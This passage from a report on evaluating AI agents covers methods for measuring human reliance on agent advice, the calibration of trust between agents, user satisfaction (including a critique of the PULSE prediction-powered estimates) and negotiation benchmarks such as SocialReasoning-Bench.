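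The two proportions also help to separate judgement from a general readiness to switch. The group switched in 69 of the 100 cases. People who switched that often at random would average 0.69 for RAIR and 0.31 for RSR, and these averages add up to 1 however often people switch at random. This group's scores add up to 1.15, so it has some ability to tell good advice from bad, though not much. An agent that merely sounded more confident might raise RAIR and lower RSR without changing their sum.

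Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found no agreement on how to do it. Ten used an approach based on comparing decisions before and after advice. Another ten took what the review calls the traditional view, which counts every accepted wrong answer as over-reliance and every rejected right answer as under-reliance, whatever the person thought at first. The remaining two used odds ratios devised by Cabitza and colleagues. Their ratio for automation bias divides the odds of over-reliance by the odds of correct self-reliance, and a value above 1 means that the AI draws people into error. For the invented group, with N = 100 cases, it is

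$$\frac{24}{100-24} \times \frac{100-16}{16} = 1.66$$

N includes cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. Adding 200 such cases would lower the ratio to 1.54 even though nobody's behavior changed, while RAIR and RSR would stay the same.

Sixteen of the 22 experiments also reported plain decision accuracy, which can rise simply because people follow a usually correct system more often. Overall appropriate reliance can rise the same way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice increased it by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but did not measurably help people tell right advice from wrong. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. Casolin and colleagues, with 274 participants, likewise found that explanations did not improve any form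 of reliance. Explanations that included examples were associated with more reliance on incorrect advice, even though they seemed to make the system easier to interpret.

### Cases the method leaves out

When a person and the AI agree at the start, the person's reliance on the AI can't be scored, because they may have relied on it or simply thought the same. Mistakes they share therefore go unrecorded, and people may be least likely to catch these. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can make people scrutinise its reasoning less.

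More accurate agents make the measurement harder because they leave fewer cases where the person is right and the agent is wrong. Suppose people are right on 70% of questions and the agent on 90%, independently of each other. Out of 200 questions, the person will be wrong and the agent right on about 54, but the person will be right and the agent wrong on only about 14. An RSR of 0.40 from 14 cases has a margin of error of about 26 percentage points either way. The evaluator can add questions that the agent gets wrong, but participants may notice that it fails unusually often and become warier than they would be in ordinary use.

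Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer may also change their behaviour. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", or making people think before they accept advice, among the interventions that improved appropriate reliance. If answering first has this effect, the method will understate over-reliance in products that show the AI's answer first.

The evidence is also narrow. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, and about a third simulated the AI system. Most involved a choice with one right answer, whereas a written report can be partly right, and personal or moral advice may have no correct answer. Few followed people over time, although reliance can change with practice. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients with help from two systems, one trained on balanced data and the other on data with too many cases of dengue fever. People's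 reliance became more appropriate over time with the balanced system, but the unbalanced one disrupted it.

### When people supervise an agent's actions

People supervising an agent rarely make their own decision before seeing the agent's. A programmer may approve each command that a coding agent proposes, or let it run and interrupt when something looks wrong. The natural unit to measure is therefore the action, and the evaluator records whether each one was right and whether the person approved it unread, checked it, rejected it or interrupted the agent. To determine whether the actions were right, experts can judge them afterwards, or the evaluator can replay them in a copy of the system.

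An approval rate is of little use without those judgements. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 950 are right, and two supervisors each approve 96%.

| | Right actions approved | Wrong actions approved | Share of wrong actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor A | 940 of 950 | 20 of 50 | 60% |
| Supervisor B | 912 of 950 | 48 of 50 | 4% |

Supervisor B does no better than someone who approves 96% of actions at random. A company that published only its users' approval rate could not show which of the two supervisors they resembled. Interruption rates are also ambiguous. They may rise because the agent has got worse, because users are watching more closely, or because experienced users have stopped approving each step and now intervene only when they see a problem. Approval and interruption rates from usage logs measure reliance, so the company also has to label a sample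 of the actions as right or wrong to measure calibration.

The share of wrong actions that reviewers stop matters because people often rely on human review to make up for an unreliable agent. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be useful when a person approves its output and unacceptable when it acts alone. Whether approval helps enough depends on how many of the wrong actions the reviewer stops. If 10% of an agent's actions are wrong, the errors that reviewers like A let through would make up 4% of all actions, compared with 9.6% for reviewers like B.

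To find out what supervisors would have decided by themselves, the evaluator can hide the agent's proposed action at a few randomly chosen steps and ask them what should happen next. This supplies the missing first decision for those steps but interrupts the work. The evaluator can also give a second group the same tasks without the agent, which provides a baseline for the group but not for each case. In a test environment, the evaluator can plant wrong actions, preferably at a realistic rate, and record time stamps to show whether supervisors interrupted the agent before or after the damage.

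An airline customer has no approve button, so she relies on the agent by acting on what it tells her, and checks by opening the policy page or phoning someone. To test this, an evaluator could recruit people, have the agent make true and false statements about the fee with the policy one click away, and record who opens it. The evaluator could explain the deception afterwards. Simulated users can't replace recruited people because they don't accurately reproduce how often people rely on an agent. If nothing distinguishes the false statements from the true ones, it is unfair to expect customers to doubt only the false ones. The best they can do in that case is check more often when more money is at stake. If customers doubt true and false statements equally, the fault may lie with the agent for sounding equally sure of everything.

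### A running estimate of trust and trustworthiness

These methods measure calibration after the fact. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that estimates it during the conversation. At each step t, the system computes an estimate of the person's trust, $\mathcal{H}_t$, and one of the machine's trustworthiness, $\mathcal{M}_t$, both between 0 and 1. It then takes the difference:

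$$\Delta_t = \mathcal{H}_t - \mathcal{M}_t$$

The system compares the difference with a threshold τ (unrelated to the benchmark's name). It reports over-trust if the difference is above τ, under-trust if it is below −τ, and good calibration in between. Either kind of miscalibration triggers a warning, and sometimes an instruction to the chatbot to explain or correct itself. The human estimate depends mostly on whether the person accepts each answer, which has a weight of 0.845, and partly on the person's ratings. The machine estimate depends on a hidden observer, who plants flaws in some answers and records a judgement of their severity.

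Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, for a total of 144 steps. Every session began in under-trust, before anyone had asked a question. The chatbot's starting value was 0.925, its underlying model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The human starting value averaged 0.658 and came from a questionnaire with seven-point scales, rescaled so that 1 becomes 0 and 7 becomes 1. In the legal sessions, where τ was 0.06, a person needed an average answer of about 6.2 out of 7 to start out calibrated. But an answer of 5 out of 7 doesn't mean that a person expects two-thirds of the chatbot's answers to be right, and a score on a general exam is not a success rate on legal tasks. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated the comparison between the two scales.

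The later steps have similar problems. In one legal session, a planted flaw cut the machine estimate from 0.730 to 0.492 while human trust was 0.876, a gap of 0.384. The participant had not yet been able to react, because the system updates the machine estimate before she sees the answer and the human estimate after she rates it. One step later, her trust fell to 0.650. Corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases of over-trust where the observer used them, but the scoring counts every correction as evidence that the machine is trustworthy, so the machine estimate was bound to rise. Although Ding and colleagues set the strictest threshold for legal tasks, those tasks triggered the fewest interventions because their gaps happened to be smaller. Across all tasks, 71.5% of steps crossed the threshold.

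The subtraction would be meaningful if both numbers measured the same quantity. For example, the evaluator could ask the person how many of the agent's next ten answers about fees will be right, then compare her reply with the number that are right. Ding and colleagues recommend starting from evidence about the current task, or giving no verdict until there is enough of it. They also want the system to keep the evidence behind each estimate, because a gap of 0.2 doesn't show which of the two numbers is wrong.

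### Trust between agents

Agents increasingly work with other agents and have to decide whose work to accept. Questionnaires are even less useful here, but an evaluator can observe how much an agent pays to check its partners. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) had four agents play an escape game in which each knew one part of a password. Checking a teammate's part cost a coin. An agent that volunteered the full password freed the team if it was right and died if it was wrong. If nobody volunteered, one agent died at random. The model under test played three of the agents, and the fourth was a script whose mistakes Chen controlled.

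Some models check more than others regardless of what their partners do, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. The table shows the average number of checks per game.

| Model | No memory | Partner always right | Partner wrong in first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
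| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

With a partner that was always right, the first four models cut their checking by roughly 60–85%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed. Most of the models reduced their checks less when the partner made an early mistake, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked no more than it did with a perfect partner. When the partner failed twice after three correct games, the trust that had formed broke down, and Opus went from 1.33 checks per game to 2.51.

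Models also differed in whom they checked. After the early mistake, the share of GPT-5.1's checks aimed at the culprit rose from 7% to 48%, while Opus and Sonnet kept spreading theirs across the whole team. Trust recovered more slowly than it formed, and its recovery depended on the timing of failures. After two failures in a row, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the culprit. After two failures far apart, it aimed only 24% there, about the same as after a single failure. An agent that only counted failures would treat both cases alike, but treating them differently would make sense if a partner's failures came in runs, since two together would then suggest a lasting fault.

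Chen's measure shows how much an agent's trust changes but gives no standard for how much it should change. Less checking is plainly better when the partner is perfect, but when the partner sometimes fails, the right amount depends on how much the agent loses by checking and how much it loses by making an error. In this game, the penalty for not volunteering caused almost all of Gemini 2.5 Flash's deaths and misplaced trust caused very few, but a harsher penalty for wrong passwords could have favoured its caution.

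### Reacting to evidence and relying correctly

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, supply such a standard. Their benchmark has 324 scenarios in 23 categories of joint work, such as choosing between advisers or allocating reviews. In each one, a model makes three decisions in turn about whether to rely on a partner, test it, help it or take over the work. The scenario states how partners perform and what every action and failure costs, so a program can work out the best choice at each point. It uses

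$$Q(a) = k(a) + \sum_f p(f \mid a)\,V(a,f)$$

Here k(a) is the expected immediate cost of action a, and p(f | a) is the chance that the action produces feedback f, both estimated from the information available to the model so far. V(a, f) is the lowest expected cost of the decisions that remain after that feedback. Q(a) is the expected total cost from this decision on if the model takes action a and then chooses optimally. The program starts with the third decision, after which there are no more costs, and works backwards.

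The regret of a decision is its expected loss minus that of the best action. Dividing by the regret of the worst available action gives normalised regret, which runs from 0 to 1 and makes scenarios with different losses comparable.

In one scenario, an archive team can test a junior source, at a cost of 0.30, before relying on it. The test is expected to save only 0.046 by improving later decisions, so it raises the expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262, a regret of 0.253. If the worst action had an expected cost of 12.009, the normalised regret would be 0.253/2, or about 13%. Six of the seven models chose to test. After the source succeeded, Gemini 3.8 Flash made the best choices for the rest of the scenario, so an evaluator who looked only at its later decisions would have missed the wasteful test.

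The table gives the results in per cent. The last column comes from a separate test with 36 pairs of histories. Within each pair, the model's past actions were the same, but the evidence about the partner, or the process that produced it, differed.

| Model | Best decisions | All three decisions best | Normalised regret | Best decision in both histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0 | 96.9 | 0.22 | 100.0 |
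| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2 | 81.5 | 3.72 | 97.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0 | 74.7 | 2.96 | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1 | 77.8 | 1.19 | 94.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0 | 62.3 | 6.68 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0 | 56.5 | 5.19 | 80.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9 | 58.3 | 7.99 | 83.3 |

Accuracy and regret rank the models differently. DeepSeek made more wrong decisions than Gemini but had lower regret. GPT-5.6 Sol got all three decisions right in 314 of the 324 scenarios, so the benchmark would barely distinguish between stronger models. The scenarios are also easier than real work in one respect, because they state the partners' odds and the costs, which an agent would normally have to estimate.

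A model can change its decision when the evidence calls for it and still choose wrongly. In the paired histories, Gemini, Sonnet and DeepSeek changed their decision in every pair where the best action changed and kept it in every pair where it did not. By that test, their trust responded perfectly to evidence, yet Sonnet made the best decision in both histories in only 31 of the 36 pairs. In one pair, the best choice was to keep the basic contract after a partner's success and to move to one that paid for performance after a failure. Sonnet and Gemini also chose a costlier contract after the failure than after the success, but they chose a costlier one than they should have in both histories. They picked the performance contract after the success and a guaranteed contract after the failure.

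Counting checks can mislead in the same way. In 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to test, the seven models bought 108 unnecessary tests in total. Sixty-one would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have led to a better decision. The same models also missed cheaper ways to learn. In one task, reserving the routes of two advisers had an expected immediate cost of 1.837, while relying on one adviser cost 1.860 but would show whether that adviser's route worked. With perfect choices afterwards, the total cost was 8.681 for relying on one adviser and 9.282 for reserving both routes. Sonnet and Haiku reserved both. In seven matched pairs of tasks, Sonnet always bought an audit when one was offered and never chose the division of work that would have taught it about its partner.

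A model can make the wrong decision about when to rely on a partner even if it has an accurate belief about the partner's reliability. In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities that the evidence implied. Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six of eight but made five new ones. An evaluator therefore needs to score the decision as well as the belief.

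## Measuring user satisfaction

Evaluators can check a user's trust against the agent's record, but they have no standard for satisfaction other than the user's own account. An airline customer who rates an agent's correct refusal two out of five isn't making an error. Her rating can still mislead evaluators if the question was vague or badly timed. The larger problem is that few users give ratings, and those who do may not be representative.

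### Whom to ask

The best person to ask about satisfaction is the user who needed something from the agent. Other people who read the conversation can only say how it looks to them, and different groups may disagree. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared an LLM judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with the ratings of two panels. The scores correlated at 0.43–0.61 with the ratings of three experts, but at only 0.03–0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they weren't random, but the experts' ratings predicted them no better than the judge's scores did. A claim that a satisfaction score "agrees with humans" therefore means little unless it specifies which people gave the ratings.

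Users judge an agent against what they expected, which biases their ratings. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' evaluations of language models reflect expectations more than performance. Evaluators comparing two versions of an agent should therefore describe both in the same words and not reveal which is newer.

### When to ask, and what

Asking users to rate every message shows which replies annoyed them, but the requests interrupt them and may themselves be annoying. A survey at the end of the conversation avoids interruptions but misses users who left in frustration. Asking after each finished piece of work is a compromise that suits agents, because users have a specific result to judge.

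Some results only become clear later, so users' ratings can change. The customer who heard that her fee would lapse the day before departure might rate the agent four out of five at first and one out of five on Thursday. A follow-up survey would catch this, although fewer people will answer it and some will have forgotten the details. For *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), Balepur, Hamada and colleagues interviewed 21 computer scientists who tried an agent that writes research reports. One said it "can be a great timesaver", but this was a prediction, because nobody had used it long enough to find out. Balepur and colleagues recommend studies that follow users over time.

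A single overall rating combines the user's views of the outcome and of how the agent treated them. After a refusal, it is better to ask about these separately, because a customer may rate the outcome a one and the treatment a four. Surveys should also ask about effort separately. The number of messages is a poor substitute, since one message that requires finding old receipts can take more effort than five short replies. A question about whether the user would return should mention an alternative, such as a phone line with human staff. Otherwise, it may only measure whether the user has any choice.

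Detailed questions also make faults easier to find. Participants in a study by Balepur and colleagues separately judged the agent's profile of their interests, its proposed actions and how its report carried them out. They were satisfied in 73% of 1,044 judgements. Their complaints about the rest revealed nine common faults that the team's automatic measures had missed, such as proposed actions that would have narrowed the report too much.

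### Ratings from a deployed coding agent

The most detailed study of satisfaction with an agent in ordinary use is *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* by Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026; a different Chen from the author of the escape game). They developed a method called PULSE and applied it to OpenHands, an open-source agent that writes and repairs software. Whenever the agent stopped after working on a command, the chat window invited the user to "rate the agent's performance" from one to five stars. Because the wording refers to competence, a programmer who found the agent capable but tiresome might still give it five stars.

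If a user rated several pieces of work in a session, Chen and colleagues averaged the ratings, which loses their order. Two 5s and a 1 average 3.7 whether the agent recovered from an early failure or the user gave up after a late one, so an evaluator should keep the separate ratings too.

The study covered more than 36,000 sessions from 15,000 users. Nearly 1,000 people rated 1,747 of those sessions, or about 5%, with a mean rating of 4.07. These ratings alone barely constrain the mean for all sessions, which would be about 1.15 if every unrated session had received one star and about 4.95 if every one had received five.

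### Predicting the missing ratings

PULSE uses a statistical model to predict how users would have rated the other sessions. Its predictions depend on 15 features of a session:

- The user's tone, the number of messages she sent and the type of task.
- Seven possible failings of the agent: misunderstanding her intention, ignoring an instruction, doing too little analysis, testing or debugging, leaving the work unfinished, and adding things she hadn't asked for.
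- Five actions in git, the system programmers use to track versions of their code. They include "commit", which records a change, and "push", which sends recorded changes to a shared copy.

The language model GPT-5-mini judged the tone, task type and failings from the user's messages, and a program counted the rest from the session's log. Chen and colleagues then trained several kinds of model on the rated sessions and chose a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

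Treating predictions as if they were ratings would import the model's errors. Prediction-powered inference avoids this by using the rated sessions to measure those errors. The estimated mean is

$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{Y}_{\text{rated}} + \lambda\left(\bar{f}_{\text{unrated}} - \bar{f}_{\text{rated}}\right)$$

where Ȳ is the mean of the actual ratings, f̄ is the mean of the predictions for each group, and λ is a tuning weight. Suppose the rated sessions have a mean of 4.1, and the predictions average 4.3 for those sessions and 4.0 for the unrated ones. With a weight of 1, the corrected mean is 4.1 + (4.0 − 4.3) = 3.8. Put another way, the predictions were 0.2 too high where the evaluator could check them, so she takes 0.2 off the 4.0 as well.

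*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) introduced the tuning weight. A weight of 0 ignores the predictions and leaves the mean at 4.1, and a weight of 0.5 gives 3.95. The method picks the weight that should give the narrowest confidence interval, so poor predictions get a weight near 0. Good predictions narrow the interval because they show whether the rated sessions happened to be easier or harder than usual, and the correction removes the effect of that chance difference.

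Chen and colleagues used PULSE in four A/B tests, which randomly assigned each new conversation to one of two versions of the agent. Two tests changed the language model. The other two changed the scaffold, which is the software around the model. One of these showed users the agent's plan, and the other changed when the agent summarised its older messages to save money. The table gives the change in satisfaction in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals.

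| Change | Ratings alone | With predictions | Interval narrower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.9 (−4.0 to 11.8) | 5.0 (2.0 to 8.1) | 61.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5 (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9 (−11.6 to −2.1) | 26% |
| Plan shown to the user | 5.3 (−0.3 to 10.9) | 3.1 (1.4 to 4.9) | 65% |
| Timing of memory summaries | 3.2 (−4.7 to 11.0) | 5.8 (−1.6 to 13.2) | 5.5% |

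Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more to users than the scaffold does. That conclusion depends on the predictions, because on ratings alone, showing the plan had a larger estimated effect than moving from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4. The memory test is inconclusive because its interval includes both no effect and an effect larger than any other in the table.

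### Whether the intervals are too narrow

On average, the predictions narrowed the intervals by 39.5%, which is surprising because the forest's predictions had a correlation of only 0.29 with users' ratings. Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance of the estimate, from which the possible gain follows:

$$\frac{\text{width with predictions}}{\text{width with ratings alone}} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\rho^2}{1 + r}}$$

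Here ρ is the correlation between predictions and ratings, and r is the number of rated sessions divided by the number of unrated ones, about 0.05 for PULSE. The table compares the narrowing this formula allows with the average narrowing Chen and colleagues report for each of their three models.

| Model | Correlation with ratings | Narrowing by the formula | Narrowing reported |
|---|---|---|---|
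| Logistic regression | 0.24 | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.27 | 3.5% | 19.0% |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 4.1% | 39.5% |

Logistic regression narrows the intervals about as much as expected, but the random forest would need a correlation of about 0.8 to narrow them by 39.5%. Chen and colleagues attribute the variation between tests to how well the model explains each test's sessions. The size of the gain more likely comes from training the forest on the same ratings it then predicted. Random forests can fit their training data very closely, and the correlation of 0.29 wouldn't reflect this because it comes from cross-validation, which tests a model only on sessions left out of its training. Chen and colleagues used one trained model for all four tests and don't say whether they left each session's rating out of the training data when predicting that session.

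Reusing ratings this way makes intervals falsely narrow. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with house-price data in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*. When half of the model's training data came from the sample they were analysing, the intervals shrank to about a third of their proper width. For three of the four quantities they estimated, the 90% intervals contained the true value only about half the time. When the model was trained on separate data, the intervals contained the true value close to 90% of the time.

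An evaluator with no separate data for training a model to predict ratings can use the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). She divides the rated sessions into, say, five parts and trains five models, each on a different set of four parts. For each rated session, she then uses the prediction from the one model not trained on that session.

Until someone repeats the PULSE analysis in this way, the drop in satisfaction with GPT-5 is the safest of the four results because it is statistically significant on ratings alone. The gains from Claude Sonnet 4 and from showing the plan are significant only when the predictions are included, so they remain unconfirmed.

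Intervals can also be too narrow when one person contributes many sessions. A user who dislikes the agent's tone will probably mark it down every time, so ten of her ratings carry less information than ratings from ten people. In a study of television news, Broska and Howes found that standard 95% intervals that ignored this kind of grouping contained the true value less than 60% of the time. Grouping probably matters little for PULSE, where only about 13% of users rated more than one session, but it would matter for an agent that the same people use every day.

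### When silent users differ

Prediction-powered inference assumes that rated and unrated sessions differ only by chance. Chen and colleagues checked this by comparing the two groups on all 15 features. Rated sessions contained more user messages, with a rank-biserial correlation of 0.32. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen rated session has more messages than a randomly chosen unrated one about 66% of the time. Differences on the other features were small, around 0.1 or less. Chen and colleagues infer that users who leave ratings are more talkative or engaged, and that users who don't probably run into similar problems.

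The worked example would fail this check. If the users who left ratings were a random sample, their average prediction should be almost equal to that of the users who didn't. With 150 rated sessions and predictions that typically vary by half a star, chance would produce a gap of about 0.04, but the gap in the example is 0.3. The corrected mean of 3.8 could still be right, but only if the predictions are also 0.2 too high for users who left no rating, which nobody can check without their ratings.

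Even when features match, satisfaction itself can determine who answers, which is the worst case. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 sessions leave the user satisfied, and 6% of satisfied users leave a rating but only 3% of dissatisfied ones do. The evaluator receives 360 good ratings and 120 bad ones and concludes that 75% of users are satisfied, not 60%. The features would reveal this bias only to the extent that they are related to satisfaction, and PULSE's features are only weakly related to it. When Song and colleagues made expensive houses more likely to enter their rated sample, every method they tried gave biased results, whether or not it used predictions.

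Comparing two versions of an agent removes some of this bias if both attract the same kinds of raters, but a new version can change who responds. If talkative users are more likely to leave ratings, an agent that finishes the job in fewer messages may receive ratings from fewer of its satisfied users. Evaluators should therefore report the response rate for each version. They can also pick at random a few hundred users who left no rating, contact them another way and pay them to answer. Even if only half reply, their answers are better evidence about the users who don't leave ratings than another thousand voluntary ratings would be.

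### Guessing satisfaction from a transcript

An LLM judge can score every conversation without a survey. Chen and colleagues gave three models from 2025 the full record of each session and asked how satisfied the user was. The judges' scores correlated with users' ratings at 0.14–0.23, slightly below the 0.24–0.29 of the models trained on the 15 features. They were also off by 1.7 to 2.1 stars on average, compared with about one star for the trained models, mainly because the judges were too harsh. OpenAI's o3 rarely gave five stars, although users' ratings averaged above four. Language models that simulate users rate conversations too generously, so a model's leniency seems to depend on the role it is given.

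None of these methods comes close to replacing the user's answer. A correlation of 0.29 accounts for about 8% of the variation in ratings. In Balepur and colleagues' study, four LLM judges had to predict which outputs each participant had liked, using the same papers and reports as the participants, plus worked examples. None did significantly better than always guessing the more common answer. Some reasons for a dislike are not in the text; for example, participants rejected some proposed actions because they doubted that the agent could carry them out.

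Judges often find it easier to compare two conversations than to score one. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026), agents booked hotels and restaurants for simulated users with assigned personalities, such as anxious or disagreeable. Two LLM judges then chose which of two conversations the user would have found more satisfying. The judges were told to ignore task success, not to favour short conversations, and not to count the user's scripted thanks as a sign of satisfaction. They preferred agents instructed to adapt to the user's manner in 60% of comparisons and agents without that instruction in 35%, with the rest ties. The adaptive agents were slightly less truthful, scoring 4.61 out of 5 compared with 4.71 for the others.

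Shoaeinaeini and colleagues checked the judges against people who read 175 of the pairs. The judges agreed with these readers in 59% of cases (chance-corrected kappa 0.34), while the readers agreed with one another in 47% (kappa 0.19). This makes the judges reasonable stand-ins for human readers. But the readers were also observers, and no real user rated any of the conversations, so Shoaeinaeini and colleagues call the result a judgement of "presumed satisfaction".

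Telling a judge to ignore task success also changes what the score means. The instruction helps an evaluator separate an agent's manner from its results, but real users don't separate them. In PULSE, two of the best predictors of a user's rating were the user's tone and whether their code was pushed. A score that leaves out the result should be called something like "preferred manner", and only the user's own answer should count as satisfaction.

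### What behaviour can show

User behavior provides implicit signals of satisfaction, such as whether people edit the agent's work, abandon the conversation or come back the next day. These signals cost nothing to collect and cover all users, including those who never answer a survey, but most of them have at least two possible explanations.

*From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) covers the AI-written summaries that search engines place above their results. In ordinary search, spending more than 30 seconds on a page suggests that the user found it useful. When the page is below an AI summary, the same 30 seconds may mean that the summary failed to answer the question, or that it answered well and made the user curious. To test how well such behaviour indicates satisfaction, Wang and colleagues collected five-point ratings from a pop-up survey on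 6,589 searches and compared them with several kinds of prediction.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with users' ratings |
|---|---|
| Whether the summary was faithful to its sources | below 0.1 |
| Fixed rule about clicks and rephrased searches | 0.18 |
| Fixed rule about time spent on pages | 0.29 |
| Best LLM judge that saw only the search and summary | 0.37 |
| Random forest using behaviour and a quality score | 0.41 |
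| Language model trained to interpret each action in context | 0.46 |

Behaviour adds information that the text lacks, especially when the model accounts for what the user was looking for. But even the best correlation explains only about a fifth of the variation in ratings, and training that model took thousands of ratings, so implicit signals can extend a survey but not replace it.

The number of messages is hard to interpret as a measure of satisfaction, because a short conversation may mean that the user succeeded quickly or gave up. In the GPT-5 test, users of the lower-rated agent sent fewer messages, 13.5 on average compared with 19.2, and Chen and colleagues suggest that they gave up early. In the planning test, users who saw the plan also sent fewer messages, 13.2 compared with 19.2, but gave higher ratings. Chen and colleagues' text describes this difference in messages as an increase,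 but their figures show a decrease, which could be due to chance.

Edits are just as ambiguous. A programmer may rewrite the agent's code because it was wrong, extend it because it was good, or leave it untouched because she never read it. Edits to an agent's plan also depend on what the user thinks the agent can do. One participant in Balepur and colleagues' study avoided complex actions until he felt the agent "understood the basics". Pushing code is a clearer sign of acceptance, but its correlation with ratings in PULSE was only 0.12.

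Unless people have another option, repeat use doesn't show that they keep choosing the agent. An employee may return every day because her company pays for no other agent, and an airline customer may return because the first conversation didn't solve her problem. An evaluator can separate these cases by checking whether the new request repeats the old one, and by asking a random sample of people who stopped using the agent why they stopped.

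## Measuring conflict resolution

The airline customer who drops her demand for a fee waiver has stopped arguing, but her resentment may bring her back with a complaint. Whether her dispute counts as resolved depends on what the evaluator asks about it, and on the agent's position in it. An agent can be a party to a conflict, either against its own user, like the airline's agent, or on the user's behalf, like an agent that haggles with a seller. It can also be a mediator, a third party who helps others reach an agreement without deciding the matter for them. (Agents also advise users on their private quarrels, which can leave them less willing to make peace, as a later section explains.)

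"Resolved" can mean at least six things, and the evidence for each depends on the agent's position.

| Meaning | Agent as a party | Agent as a mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Did the two sides settle? | Did the parties settle, and would they have done so unaided? |
| Value | How much of the possible gain did the agent's side get? | Did the parties miss a deal that both would have preferred? |
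| Fairness | Did the other side get what it was entitled to? | Did one party do all the yielding? |
| Satisfaction | How does each side rate the outcome and its treatment? | How does each party rate the outcome and the mediator? |
| Relationship | Would the two sides deal with each other again? | Can the parties still work or live together? |
| Durability | Does the customer reopen the case? | Do the parties keep to the terms? |

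Benchmarks mostly measure agreement and value, which an evaluator can score as soon as the conversation ends. SOTOPIA also scores the state of the relationship, but none of the tests below measured whether a real agreement lasted.

### Negotiating on a user's behalf

In an earlier Microsoft simulated marketplace, agents accepted the first proposal they received up to 93% of the time. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* examines this weakness more closely with two kinds of task. In calendar coordination, an agent manages one day of its user's calendar and receives a meeting request from another person's agent. The user's agent has a score from 0 to 1 for how much the user values each time slot, and the other agent values the slots in the opposite order. In marketplace negotiation, the agent buys one product for a user with a private maximum price, from a seller whose private minimum is lower.

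The zone of possible agreement is the set of outcomes that both sides could accept. These are the slots free on both calendars in the calendar tasks, and the prices between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum in the marketplace. The other side always makes the first offer, which is always outside the zone.

Outcome optimality is the share of the available value that the agent obtains for its user. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, adapted both tasks to train a small model, and express the two scores as

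$$\text{marketplace} = \frac{p_{\max} - p}{p_{\max} - p_{\min}} \qquad\qquad \text{calendar} = \frac{v - v_{\min}}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}}$$

p is the agreed price, p_max is the buyer's maximum and p_min is the seller's minimum. v is the user's value for the booked slot, and v_max and v_min are her values for the best and worst slots in the zone. If the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $60, a price of $70 scores 0.75 and a price of $98 scores 0.05, although both purchases would pass a test of task success.

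Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in negotiations of at most ten rounds, always with Gemini 3 Flash on the other side. The agents almost always booked the meeting or bought the product. In the marketplace, however, all four scored at or near zero on outcome optimality, so their users paid about the most they would have accepted. Calendar scores were better but averaged less than 0.5. Microsoft then told the agents to consult every source and push for the best possible outcome. This raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.21 in the calendar tasks and 0.12 in the marketplace, but hardly changed GPT-4.1's.

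### Telling skill from luck

A good outcome doesn't prove that the agent negotiated well. A scheduling agent might always accept the other side's second offer without checking the calendar. It scores 1 if that offer happens to be the user's favourite slot, but the same habit could score 0 on another day. Luck averages out over many tasks, but a company deciding whether to let an agent negotiate unsupervised also needs to know whether its good results came from a method that will keep working.

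Microsoft therefore adds a process score called due diligence, the share of the agent's decisions that match those of a fixed program. The program works out what a competent representative would do at each point, such as gathering information first, opening with the user's best option, and conceding only after trying better ones. Splitting both scores at 0.5 sorts the negotiations into four types.

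| | Due diligence below 0.5 | Due diligence 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome optimality 0.5 or more** | Lucky | Robust |
| **Outcome optimality below 0.5** | Negligent | Ineffective |

All four models were robust in more than half of the calendar tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash was robust in 90%. In the marketplace, GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95% of tasks, while the other three were ineffective in about 90%. On outcome optimality alone, all four models would have scored almost the same in the marketplace, although GPT-4.1 hardly negotiated and the others negotiated without success.

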